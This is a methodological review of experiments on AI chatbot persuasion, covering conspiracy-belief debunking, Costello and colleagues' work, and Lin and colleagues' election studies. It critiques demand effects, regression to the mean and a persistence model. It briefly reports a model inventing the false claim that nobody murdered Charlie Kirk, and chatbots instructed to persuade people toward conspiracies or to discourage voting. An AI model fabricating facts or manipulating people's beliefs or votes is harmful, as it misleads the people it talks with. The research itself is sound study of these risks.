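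None of these experiments had a control group without a persuasive conversation, so the percentages compare raw changes in ratings. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer, and extreme first answers tend to drift toward the middle even without persuasion. If ratings rose by 8 points without a warning and by 4 with one, but 2 points of each rise were drift, the warning would have cut persuasion from 6 points to 2. That is a reduction of two thirds, rather than the half calculated from the raw changes.

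### Whether resistance rules out compliance

These results are evidence against only the simplest kind of demand effect, in which most participants give whatever answer they think the researchers want. If participants were doing that, a notice that spelled out the desired answer should have made them change their ratings more, but they changed them less.

It doesn't rule out a smaller amount of compliance, because a warning also makes people wary. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the disclosure of intent reported arguing more against the chatbot in their heads. In their messages, 15.5% of them used an explicit phrase of disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people who saw no notice. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strongest warning led people to write more and argue more. This resistance could easily outweigh any increase in compliance.

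The notice may not have increased compliance much. On a seven-point scale of awareness of a persuasion attempt, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants averaged about 4.6 without the notice, already above the midpoint, and the notice raised this by only about 0.6. People inclined to comply may have done so in both groups, in which case comparing the groups would not reveal their compliance.

A warning can also create its own demand effect. Someone who reads that a chatbot has been instructed to change their opinion may conclude that the researchers want to see whether people can resist, or may not want to look gullible. They might then report less change than occurred. The invented figures below show three ways a warning could halve a 12-point change.

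| | Real change, no notice | Adjustment to suit researchers | Measured | Real change, with notice | Adjustment to suit researchers | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers sincerely | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Some people comply in both groups | 8 | +4 | 12 | 2 | +4 | 6 |
| The notice leads people to hide their change | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | −6 | 6 |

The ratings are identical in all three cases, so they can't show which one is true. In the transcripts, participants disagreed during the conversation and not only at the final question, which makes the last row less likely to be the complete explanation. This disagreement doesn't help distinguish the first row from the second.

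### Paying for correct answers

Another approach is to pay participants for correct answers, so that agreeing just to be polite can lose them money. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events. Each question had two possible answers. Of 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, while the rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for persuading them. A random draw for each question decided whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

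| Share of answers correct | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right, so Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers, which cost participants money. When Liu and colleagues left out the forecasting questions, whose answers nobody yet knew, the drop was about 19 points. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people working alone got 75.3% right, compared with 57.8% for those the model misled.

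The payment discourages polite agreement most when participants firmly believe a different answer. A person who is 90% sure of one answer but gives the other to be agreeable reduces their chance of the reward from 90% to 10%. A person who is 55% sure reduces it only from 55% to 45%, so the payment does little to prevent polite answers from people who are close to guessing.

Participants' responses over the course of the quiz also look more like judgment than politeness, since polite participants would have had no reason to stop agreeing with Claude after catching it in an error. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude defended the wrong one, they followed its later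 advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

More recent experiments on questions with correct answers offer weaker evidence of the same kind. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that enjoying effortful thinking was the trait most clearly linked to resisting an AI's arguments. This would make sense if people were weighing the arguments, but people who enjoy thinking might also be less inclined to defer to anyone.

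The quiz experiment shows that chatbots can change answers that people have a financial reason to get right. It can't show how much of a 12-point shift on a tax proposal is sincere, because that question has no correct answer for researchers to reward. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that changing one's mind about a trivia question is easier than giving up a political position. And participants who can't answer a question may sensibly follow a knowledgeable partner without forming a belief that would last beyond the quiz.

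### Effects that last for months

Some AI persuasion experiments have detected effects five to ten months after the conversation, which seems hard to explain by a wish to please the researchers. Any pressure participants felt right after talking with the chatbot should be gone by then. They have also had time to forget what the study was about, and the later survey need not remind them.

The argument is strong against momentary politeness, but participants may also want to look consistent in follow-up surveys. The same research team usually asks the same people the same question again, and those who remember giving a higher rating after the conversation may repeat it. They only need to remember that the chatbot had won them over, not the exact rating they gave, which few people will recall after several months. People in the control group would repeat their unchanged opinions, so the difference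 between the groups could persist even if it began as compliance.

Mummolo and Peterson describe an earlier panel study in which Druckman and Leeper asked their key question only in the final survey, so that participants would not feel pressure to keep their opinions stable. A chatbot study could do the same for a random half of its participants by skipping the rating immediately after the conversation. If that half showed the same effect months later, remembered answers could not be the cause. Broockman and Kalla disguised the follow-ups to their canvassing experiment as an unrelated opinion poll, which also keeps participants from linking the survey to the original researchers.

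Hiding the persuasion itself would be a stronger test. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the chatbot had instructions to argue its case only when it could avoid arousing suspicion, although participants can still notice covert persuasion.

Demand effects can make the retained share too low or too high as a measure of durability. Suppose an immediate effect of 10 points consists of 6 points of real persuasion and 4 points from participants giving the answers they think researchers want, and that 3 points remain at follow-up. The retained share is 30%. If all 3 remaining points are real persuasion, half of the original 6 points have lasted, so 30% understates durability. If 2 of the 3 come from participants repeating their earlier answers, only 1 of the 6 real points (17%) remains, so 30% overstates it.

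## Conspiracy beliefs two months after a conversation

The best-known evidence that AI persuasion can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand ran two experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In the data record they corrected in 2026, they report that belief immediately fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. Campaign advertisements, by comparison, lose most of their effect within days.

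### How participants named and rated a belief

Participants here each rated a summary of their own belief, whereas most persuasion experiments give everyone the same statements to rate. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the procedure with new participants. People first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. On the next page they gave the evidence, events or experiences behind their belief. A language model condensed these answers into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

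The chatbot then argued against the belief over three rounds, answering the participant's own reasons, and the participant rated the same statement again. The control group talked with an AI about something unrelated. In the 2026 repeat, the control topics were the American medical system, firefighters, and whether cats or dogs make better companions.

This method ensures that the chatbot argues against something the participant believes, but it makes the rating harder to interpret. Suppose the statement reads "NASA staged the moon landing, as the waving flag proves." Someone who learns why the flag moved might lower their rating and still think that NASA staged the landing. *Just the Facts* tested for this by leaving participants' evidence out of the statement for one group. Their belief fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 under the usual procedure, so concessions about the evidence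 alone don't seem to explain the result. Another group rated their belief before describing their evidence, in case writing it down had distorted the first rating. Their belief fell by 10.3 points.

In the corrected data for the 2024 study, 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second passed the screening, and 2,044 of them gave both ratings. Only the first experiment had follow-ups, at ten days and two months. About 78% of both the treatment and control groups completed the ten-day follow-up. The equal return rates are reassuring, although different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each group.

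### Regression to the mean

Because these experiments admitted only believers, some decline in belief would have occurred whatever the chatbot did. Among people who rate a statement at 80, those who would usually say 70 outnumber those who would usually say 90, because fewer people hold such extreme views. Statisticians call the resulting fall in the average regression to the mean, and in the simplest case its size follows from the correlation r between the two ratings:

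expected second rating = population average + r × (first rating − population average)

If the population average is 50 and r is 0.9, people who first answered 80 will average 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 77 the second time, a 3-point fall without any persuasion.

The control group was selected in the same way, so its ratings show how much of the decline would have happened anyway. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, belief fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, among people who debated their conspiracy theory with GPT-5.2, and 1.4 points in the control group, which had an unrelated chat. Regression to the mean therefore accounts for at most about a tenth of the drop after the debate. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it after the debate, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

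The control group matters even more at a follow-up. People may remember their first rating minutes later and stay close to it, but after two months they have probably forgotten it, so their ratings can drift further. A retained share calculated without the controls would include that extra drift as if it were lasting persuasion.

Regression to the mean also complicates claims about who changes most. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. An AI checked their claims and tailored its arguments either to their information or to their values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claims more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and neither version was clearly more effective than the other. The strongest deniers showed the largest decreases.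 But extreme first ratings tend to fall furthest anyway, and they have the most room to fall, so these participants should be compared with equally strong deniers in the control group. *Just the Facts* made that kind of comparison for conspiracy beliefs in general and found that the effect did not vary detectably with the strength of the initial belief.

### Why the effects look so large in standard deviations

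The two 2024 experiments had effects of 1.15 and 0.79 SD, which are very large for a conversation of a few minutes. This is probably partly because everyone started in the upper half of the scale, which makes the SD small. In *Just the Facts*, the treatment and control groups differed by 13.1 points, or 0.88 SD. With an SD of 25, which would be ordinary if participants' beliefs spanned the whole scale, the same difference would be about 0.5 SD.

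Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's review for the AI Trials Observatory (November 2026) gives an average reduction of 0.45 SD across nine trials, well below the 2024 figures. Later chatbots may have been less persuasive, but the gap could also come from the samples or from the SD that each trial used.

### The correction of the 2024 study

In 2026 *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while the journal investigates. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the published analysis had applied the screening rules inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

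Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who had reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. His experiments and the 2026 repeat make it very unlikely that the data errors caused the immediate effect. The evidence for the two-month result is weaker because it comes from the follow-ups to a single experiment.

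### Other beliefs and stated intentions

The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed, though by only 2.46 points on a 0–100 scale. This reduction is interesting because participants can't produce it by conceding one argument or repeating the rating they remember giving one statement.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand also asked participants what they intended to do, and found that the conversations shifted intentions related to the conspiracy theory. The corrected analysis of the question about taking part in protests uses only the second of the two survey waves in the second experiment.

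These answers are stated intentions, not behaviour. It is easy to say that one will stay away from a protest, and someone who says so may never have planned to go. The intentions are also open to the same demand effects as the belief ratings, since participants report both in the same survey. To measure behaviour, the researchers would have had to observe what participants did afterwards, such as which accounts they followed or which posts they shared.

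### Beliefs about events that are still unfolding

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot reduces conspiracy beliefs about an event when hardly anyone knows what happened. On older topics such as the moon landing, a chatbot can draw on decades of published rebuttals. The researchers recruited people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analyzed data from 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 with conspiratorial views about the second.

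Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, the conversations reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. They also reduced belief more than a list of 15 verified facts did. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model generated the false claim that nobody had murdered Kirk. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, and removing them barely changed the immediate results.

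In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with 3 in the cats-and-dogs group and none in the group that read the list. The main analysis counted everyone who quit as having unchanged beliefs, which keeps the result from reflecting only the most receptive participants.

Two months after the Trump experiment, 270 of 462 believers (58%) answered questions about a second attempt on Trump's life. Those who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about it. The Kirk follow-up was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance. It took place about a month after the conversations and reached 872 believers. It found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church. The difference was 0.5 points, with an interval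 from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 higher. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but adjusting for who had returned reduced the difference to 2.3 points, and it was no longer significant.

A further analysis used the change in each person's belief during the Kirk experiment, whatever its cause. An estimated 12% of that change was visible in beliefs about the church shooting and 19% in beliefs about other conspiracy theories. These percentages relate a change in one belief to the later level of another, so they don't measure how much of the original change lasted. People who change their minds easily may also differ in other ways from those who don't. Costello and Rabb's team did not report asking about the original belief again, so the study provides little evidence of how long the debunking itself lasted.

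### Who is speaking, and for which side

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin and colleagues tested whether the large effects occur because people defer to an AI they think is neutral. Some of the 955 participants believed they were talking with a human. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the reduction did not depend on whether participants perceived the AI as a machine or a person.

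The first experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 participants, removed other possible ingredients one at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Usual version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
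| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. The experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the small gaps between the other versions are weak evidence that those versions differed. Still, at least half of the effect probably remained despite the warning about the AI's aim. The blunter disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on policy issues cut the change by about half.

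The second experiment replaced the dialogue with a single message tailored to the participant's belief. The message produced an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, so most of the persuasion doesn't require a conversation.

The method can also persuade people that a conspiracy theory is true, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. Starting with unsure participants suits this comparison because it leaves room to move in both directions and avoids most of the regression to the mean that comes from selecting firm believers.

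In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues also applied the method to prejudice and found that it reduced these beliefs. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which supported the study, describes the reduction as durable and says participants came to view Jews more favourably.

### What ratings miss about the conversation

Communication scholars Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that this line of research defines persuasion too narrowly, and that ratings before and after a conversation can't show how people understood it. The same reply may strike one person as expert advice and another as a corporate script. In the public transcripts of the 2024 study, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as gullible. One told it,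 "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Resistance was central to the conversations of those most invested in their theory. Wardle and colleagues worry that an average can hide such people, including some whose belief the conversation may have reinforced. They accept that randomised experiments are essential, but want researchers to also measure what participants think of the chatbot beforehand and study the transcripts.

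The best reply is that random assignment gives a valid average effect even if no one understands how it came about, and that experiments can also test interpretations. Boissin and colleagues varied who participants thought they were talking to, and *Just the Facts* varied what they knew about the AI's purpose. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the effect was 2.1 points larger for each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, which participants rated beforehand. But people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still showed an effect of 10.7 points. The two-month follow-up also partly addresses the complaint about short-term measurement.

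The reply is weaker on reinforcement, because the average can fall even when some people's belief grows stronger. If ratings fall by 20 points for 80 people in 100 and rise by 10 for the other 20, the average still falls by 14. Some ratings in the control group also rise by chance, so researchers would have to compare the two groups to show that the conversation caused the rises. They can use transcripts to decide which kinds of people to look at, but not to determine what those people would have answered without the conversation.

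### Why the change may have lasted

The simplest explanation is that participants learned something. A person who hears a convincing account of why a building collapsed may still remember it two months later, whereas the effect of a stirring appeal wears off. This fits Coppock's finding that the effects of treatments supplying new information lasted longer than those of others. It also fits the weak result when the AI could not use facts, but that result comes from ratings made right after the conversation. To find out whether facts make persuasion last, researchers would need to follow up participants from both the facts and no-facts conditions and compare how much of the initial effect remained in each group.

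Facts can't fully explain why changes in conspiracy beliefs last. Chatbots that argued about political candidates also relied on facts, and were less than half as persuasive without them. Yet only about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Changes in policy attitudes also partially fade.

How long a change lasts may depend on the kind of belief. Whether the government staged an attack is a question of fact, and a believer may have only a few reasons for thinking so. If the chatbot explains those away, little is left to restore the belief. Support for a candidate or a tax depends on values, loyalties and many separate considerations, so one good argument changes it for a while, until the others outweigh that argument again. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds may not be sharply distinct. The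 belief that tax cuts pay for themselves also concerns a question of fact, yet it is tied to party loyalty much as a policy attitude is.

What people hear after the conversation could matter just as much. Voters in an election keep hearing arguments from both sides, while someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may not come across it again for months. On this view, the same factual belief would fade quickly if the person went back to a forum full of believers. *Just the Facts* found no detectable link between the immediate effect and how many friends and relatives shared the conspiracy belief, but their influence might only appear later.

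The change in ratings may also have outlasted the change in belief, if participants tried to match the answers they remembered giving when they completed the follow-up. Their belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot never mentioned changed slightly too, which suggests that a wish to be consistent is not the only explanation. But that change is too small to show how much of the main effect was genuine.

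Comparing conspiracy studies with election studies can't show whether factual beliefs last longer than political support, because the studies differ in participants, chatbots, questions and timing. A better test would use one chatbot and one policy, such as a minimum wage rise. The chatbot would argue that the rise costs few jobs, and participants would rate their belief in that claim and their support for the policy, both right after the conversation and two months later. If belief in the claim persisted while support for the policy faded, that would be good evidence that factual beliefs last longer. If both faded, the durability of the conspiracy results would more likely come from the choice of participants or from what they heard after the conversation.

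## Candidate preferences a month after a conversation

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) tested whether conversations with chatbots could change voters' candidate preferences before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. It reported that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The experiments give good evidence of an immediate effect, but the evidence for the one-third figure is much weaker, because the figure comes from a statistical model that can produce such a number even when no persuasion has lasted.

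### Three elections and a ballot measure

The US experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024 with 2,306 participants from two online survey platforms. They rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump), chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and wrote a few sentences about it. They then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that could search the web and was randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. Afterwards they rated their preference again.

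Lin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. But a press summary by Nature Asia (2025) describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers did not tell them this beforehand, though participants may well have worked it out, since the chatbot favoured one candidate throughout.

The US experiment had no control conversation, so its effect is the difference between people who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot and people who talked with the pro-Harris one. That difference was 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved its audience by about 1.4 points, which is the figure to compare with effects measured against a control conversation. The difference was about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 1.9 when it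 was about a candidate's personal qualities. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

The effects were more than three times as large before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). With the usual instructions, participants who talked to the two sides' chatbots ended up 10.0 points apart in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland.

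Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the smaller American effect. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. A second task may also have muddled the American chatbots' message. They had to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, so a Harris supporter could be told both that Trump was the better choice and that voting hardly mattered. The researchers dropped the discouragement in Canada and Poland.

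A fourth experiment, in the week before the November 2024 election, concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Its 501 participants rated their support from 0 to 100. Those with the strongest views either heard a chatbot argue against their position, which left them room to move on the scale, or talked with a control chatbot. Strong opponents who heard the case for the measure ended 14.8 points above strong opponents in the control group (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters who heard the case against it ended 5.6 points below their controls (interval 2.3 to 8.9). Participants with less extreme views heard the case for or against the measure, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart. This gap again compares two opposing persuaders, so it overstates the effect of either one.

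### From a preference to a stated vote

A shift on the candidate scale may not change how anyone votes. A committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98, for example, still strongly favors the same candidate. One referee raised this problem in the reports and replies that *Nature* published under the manuscript's title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale and what had persuaded them.

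Lin and colleagues agreed that movement at the extremes probably wouldn't affect votes. They pointed to a separate question rather than a count of people who crossed 50. The question was about how participants would vote if the election were held today, and its options included other candidates and not voting. The table shows the gaps between the two opposing chatbots under the usual instructions.

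| | Candidate preference (points) | Would vote for the first candidate (percentage points) | Would vote for the second candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (Harris, Trump) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada (Carney, Poilievre) | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland (Trzaskowski, Nawrocki) | 9.9 | 9.5 | 6.3 |

Measuring vote choice is a good way to address the worry about token concessions, because participants can't change their vote by two points the way they can change a rating. For every 100 Americans in each group, about three more said they would vote for Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking with the pro-Trump one. The American analysis was exploratory, but the Canadian and Polish analyses were preregistered and found larger shifts.

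The question about votes also helps answer an objection that Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu raised in their signed review. They pointed out that a single scale running from one candidate to the other hides what people think of each. A rating of 50 could come from someone who likes both candidates, dislikes both or doesn't care. They also wondered whether forcing a comparison had inflated the effect. Lin and colleagues replied that the comparison gave the cleanest measure of what the chatbots were trying to change, and that answers to the question about votes, which offered more than two choices, had shifted by a similar amount.

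A third outcome was participants' own rating, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to vote. In the US, supporters of each candidate rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher after talking with their own side's chatbot than after talking with the other side's. At least half of them had started at 100, so their ratings could not rise. Among those who started lower, the gap was 4 points for Trump supporters and 5 for Harris supporters. The attempts to discourage people from voting had no detectable effect. In Canada, the chatbots did not significantly raise the stated likelihood of voting overall, and in Poland they raised it significantly only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

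People's stated likelihood of voting is a poor guide to actual turnout, because saying that one will vote takes no effort and sounds responsible. The average American participant put their chance of voting at well over 80%, which is higher than turnout in any modern US presidential election. Some of this difference may be real, since people who join political surveys are probably more likely to vote than average. But a chatbot that raises someone's rating from 90 to 95 may only have reminded them that voting is a civic duty.

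Another referee criticised the lack of any measure of real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues replied that they had deliberately tried not to affect the election. They debriefed participants before election day, telling them that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and that they shouldn't treat its messages as impartial advice. This was ethically sound, but it means the experiments can support claims only about stated votes, as is generally true of AI persuasion research.

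### The follow-up and the one-third figure

Only the US experiment had a follow-up. Between 4 October and 2 November 2024, 1,936 of the 2,306 participants (84%) answered the questions again, on average 41 days after the conversation. Lin and colleagues did not base their main estimate of persistence on the difference between the two groups at that point. They used each person's three ratings: t0 before the conversation, t1 just after it, and t2 at the follow-up. They then fitted this equation:

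t2 − t0 = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0 + error

The coefficient b1 is supposed to be the share of the immediate change that lasted. If everyone kept all of their change, t2 − t0 would equal t1 − t0 and b1 would be 1. If the changes disappeared completely, the immediate change would, on this reasoning, not predict the later one, and b1 would be 0. For candidate preference, the estimate was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44), which is the source of the one-third figure.

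Lin and colleagues chose this model for its statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect that exists. By the time of a follow-up, persuasion has usually faded and some participants have left, so the study has to detect a smaller effect in a smaller sample. People who never changed their minds make this harder, because they have no change to retain and only add noise to a comparison of groups. The model avoids this problem by estimating how much of each person's own change lasted.

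Lin and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, using 400 combinations of sample size, effect size, variation between people and true persistence, with 1,000 runs for each. The immediate effect was statistically significant in 83% of the combinations. At the follow-up, the difference between the assigned groups was significant in only 41%, while b1 was significant in 85%. The average b1 matched the true persistence in every combination. They concluded that in 42% of the combinations (83% minus 41%), a researcher who relied on the difference between groups would wrongly decide that nothing had lasted.

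That last step assumes a researcher would treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Coppock's retained share was meant to avoid this mistake.

Nai and Vargiu checked the analysis code and wrote that parts of it, including the simulations, were "a bit more advanced than we are comfortable fully evaluating". They suggested that a statistical expert review those parts. In the published reply, the researchers thanked them and said the code repository had been updated, but didn't take up the suggestion.

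### How random error imitates lasting persuasion

In the simulation, only the follow-up rating contains random error. The simulated t0 is a person's exact attitude, and t1 is that attitude plus the exact effect of the conversation. In real surveys, every rating contains random error, and Lin and colleagues' results show signs of this. Canadian supporters of Mark Carney who had said they were 100% certain to vote became slightly less certain after a chatbot urged them to vote. When Polish participants who had said they were certain to vote became less certain too, Lin and colleagues attributed the drop to regression to the mean, which requires random error in the first ratings.

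Random error in t0 is a problem because both the immediate and later changes are measured from t0. For example, two people might both have a true attitude of 60 throughout. The first answers 54, then 60, then 60. Both of her changes are +6, so she appears to have been lastingly persuaded. The second answers 60, then 66, then 60. His immediate change is +6 and his later change is 0, so his persuasion appears to have worn off. On average, half of their immediate change appears to have lasted, even though neither changed their mind.

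The general result takes only a few lines. It is an original calculation, and neither the paper nor the referees' reports contain it. Suppose that attitudes never change and that every rating is a person's true attitude plus fresh random error of the same size, so that any two ratings correlate at r. Adding t0 to both sides of the equation turns it into an ordinary forecast of t2 from t1 and t0, in which b1 is still the coefficient on t1. With all three correlations equal to r, the standard formula for two predictors gives

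b1 = (r − r²) ÷ (1 − r²) = r(1 − r) ÷ [(1 − r)(1 + r)] = r ÷ (1 + r)

At r = 0.9, b1 is 0.47, so an analyst using this model would conclude that almost half of the persuasion had lasted, even though nobody in the study was persuaded. More reliable ratings don't help, since b1 is 0.49 at r = 0.97. t0 and t1 measure a person's fixed attitude equally well, so the best forecast of t2 gives them nearly equal weight.

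Lin and colleagues added t0 to the equation, although their preregistered plan did not include it, because a shared first rating can create a false relationship between two changes. In the example with no persuasion, adding t0 only lowers the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.47. Most of the variation in t0 comes from real differences between Harris and Trump supporters, so controlling for it removes very little of the random error.

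The paper describes the results without the t0 control as virtually identical, but the supplement doesn't support this. For stated turnout, leaving out t0 raised the coefficient from 0.39 to 0.55 among Harris supporters and from 0.44 to 0.56 among Trump supporters. For candidate preference, the supplement gives 0.72 with the same interval as a different estimate in the preceding section, which is probably a copying error.

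They also argue that outside influences are unlikely to have distorted the result, because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. That reasonably answers the concern that a news event changed people's minds between t0 and t1, but it doesn't address random error, which can occur however short the gap is.

### Why 0.34 could still mean that nothing lasted

The reported coefficient is below 0.47, so the example with no persuasion at all doesn't describe the US experiment. That is no surprise, since the chatbots clearly did have an immediate effect. A more realistic case combines random error with real changes that fade. When ratings are highly reliable, the coefficient is then approximately

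b1 ≈ w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × p

Here p is the share of people's real changes that lasted, and w is the share of the variance in measured immediate changes that comes from random error. This error moves the coefficient towards one half. The table shows which values of p would produce the reported 0.34.

| Share of variance in immediate changes due to random error (w) | Share of real change that lasted (p) |
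|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| One quarter | 29% |
| One half | 18% |
| Two thirds | 2% |

The last row could hold even if participants weren't especially careless. Random error would account for two thirds of the variance in measured change if the error in each rating had an SD of 6 points and the real effect of the conversation also varied between people with an SD of 6 points. The American ratings were so polarised that their SD was about 42 points, so errors and effects of this size would leave a correlation of 0.97 between the first two ratings, which is about what the experiment found.

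The true value of w could also be much lower, because participants gave the first two ratings minutes apart. Anyone who remembered their first answer may have repeated it, which would remove error from the immediate change. Under these assumptions, p could be anywhere from roughly zero to 34%.

A control conversation would have helped to show whether the coefficient reflects lasting persuasion. If some participants had chatted about travel instead, the researchers could have fitted the same equation to their ratings alone. A coefficient well above zero in that group would have to have had another cause.

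### The difference between the assigned groups

The retained share avoids this problem because random assignment makes errors in t0 about equally common in both groups, so they cancel in the subtraction. If persuasion has completely worn off, the expected difference at follow-up is zero, however unreliable the ratings are.

Lin and colleagues later added an analysis comparing the assigned groups at the follow-up. They report the difference in candidate preference only as 26% of the original effect, which would be about 0.7 of the original 2.9 points. It was not significantly different from zero (p > 0.1), and they give no confidence interval. Even if the original effect is treated as exactly known, a p-value above 0.1 implies a 95% interval running at least from −5% to 57% of that effect. The data are therefore compatible with the effect fading completely and with more than half of it remaining.

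For stated votes, the supplement does give intervals. The gaps in this table are in percentage points.

| | Immediate gap | Gap at follow-up (95% interval) | Retained share | Coefficient b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Harris | 3.06 | 2.97 (0.44 to 5.50) | 97% | 0.50 |
| Would vote for Trump | 2.22 | 0.04 (−2.55 to 2.64) | 2% | 0.63 |

The two methods give opposite results for which effect lasted longer. The coefficient is higher for voting for Trump, where the difference between the groups had almost disappeared, than for voting for Harris, where it had hardly changed. The intervals are so wide that this could be chance, and neither 97% nor 2% is a believable estimate of durability. Even the Harris result is barely significant after correcting for the number of tests. Still, these are the only follow-up comparisons of the assigned groups with published intervals, and they do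 not support a precise figure of one third.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that the differences between groups are similar in size to what their model implies. The differences were 26% of the initial effect on candidate preference, 42% of the effect on turnout among Harris supporters and 36% among Trump supporters, compared with model estimates of 34%, 39% and 44%. This similarity is the best argument for their conclusion, and all three differences point in the expected direction, which makes it more likely that some persuasion lasted. But none of the differences is significantly different from zero, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

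Lin and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which gives a lasting effect on candidate preference of 0.82 points (interval 0.44 to 1.38). The analysis starts from random assignment, but its estimate is the immediate effect multiplied by the same persistence coefficient. If random error inflates the coefficient, it inflates the product too, so the estimate may not measure persistence even though its interval is narrow and clearly above zero.

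Attrition is a smaller concern. One referee suspected that people willing to finish a conversation with a chatbot might also be easier for it to persuade, and asked when the others had dropped out. Lin and colleagues couldn't tell, because their software saved only complete conversations. They replied that 2,306 of the 2,457 people who completed the first questions had finished the study, and that dropout rates didn't differ detectably between the groups, either during the study or at the follow-up. This doesn't rule out the referee's concern, because people who dislike chatbots could have left both groups at the same rate. The results would then apply only to people willing to stay.

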